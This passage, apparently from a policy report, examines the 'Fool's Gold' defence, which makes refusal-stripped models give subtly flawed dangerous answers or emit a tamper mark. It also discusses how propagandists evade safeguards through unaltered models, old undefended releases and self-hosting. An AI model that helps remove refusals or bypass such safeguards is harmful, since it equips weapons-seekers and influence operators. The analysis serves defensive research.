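Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* method assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the altered model unreliable. During training, the developer simulates the removal and rewards the model for answering dangerous questions confidently but with a critical mistake, such as a wrong quantity. Training also penalises any change in the model's behaviour while its refusals are intact. Ordinary users should notice no difference, while someone who strips out the refusals gets instructions that look right but often fail.

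The method met its targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, between 51% and 90% of the altered models' answers to dangerous chemical and biological questions contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. An attacker who compared 64 answers to each question could still put together a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on one model, and for considerably more on some others.

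The defence works because mistakes seriously set back someone following a procedure, and checking every detail takes time. Influence operators rarely have that problem. An invented story about a minister's villa is just as useful if it gets the price wrong. Even a model that got every fact wrong could write comments for fake accounts, as long as it wrote fluently and took the operator's side.

#### A mark that appears after tampering

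One of Russinovich's preliminary experiments may be more relevant to propaganda than the main result. To check that the training method worked, Russinovich taught a model to produce a harmless, fixed string of text only after someone had removed its refusals. On new prompts, the string appeared in 0.55% of the normal model's responses and 99.98% of the altered model's.

Although Russinovich didn't test the idea, a developer could in principle use the same technique to make altered models mark their own propaganda. Unlike the watermarks on hosted services, this mark would come from the model itself, so an operator couldn't remove it by changing the software that picks each word. A fixed string would be easy to find and delete, so a practical version would need a subtle pattern. That pattern would be hard to detect in a short post, and further training might remove it.

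A bigger problem is that a defence that responds to tampering would not stop the many operators who can get what they need from unaltered models. The unaltered models in the small-model study wrote all 11,520 political replies without a refusal, and the Ministral models wrote posts for most of the harmful claims on InfoOps Bench.

Developers also can't add new safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Fool's Gold* protects only a model's first release, because an attacker who can find an undefended copy will use that instead. CopyCop can keep using the Llama 3 models on its server whatever safeguards Meta adds to its next release, and those models already write well enough for a fake local newspaper.

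Better refusal training could still hinder people who use an open model as downloaded, and it could hinder a larger share of those who rent one from a hosting company. The company can add filters, keep records and ban accounts, much as OpenAI does. To avoid all these safeguards, an operator would have to find a technician and set up a server, which costs about $1,100 in labour by the estimate above. That might deter someone like the Kenyan marketer, but it would not deter the GRU.
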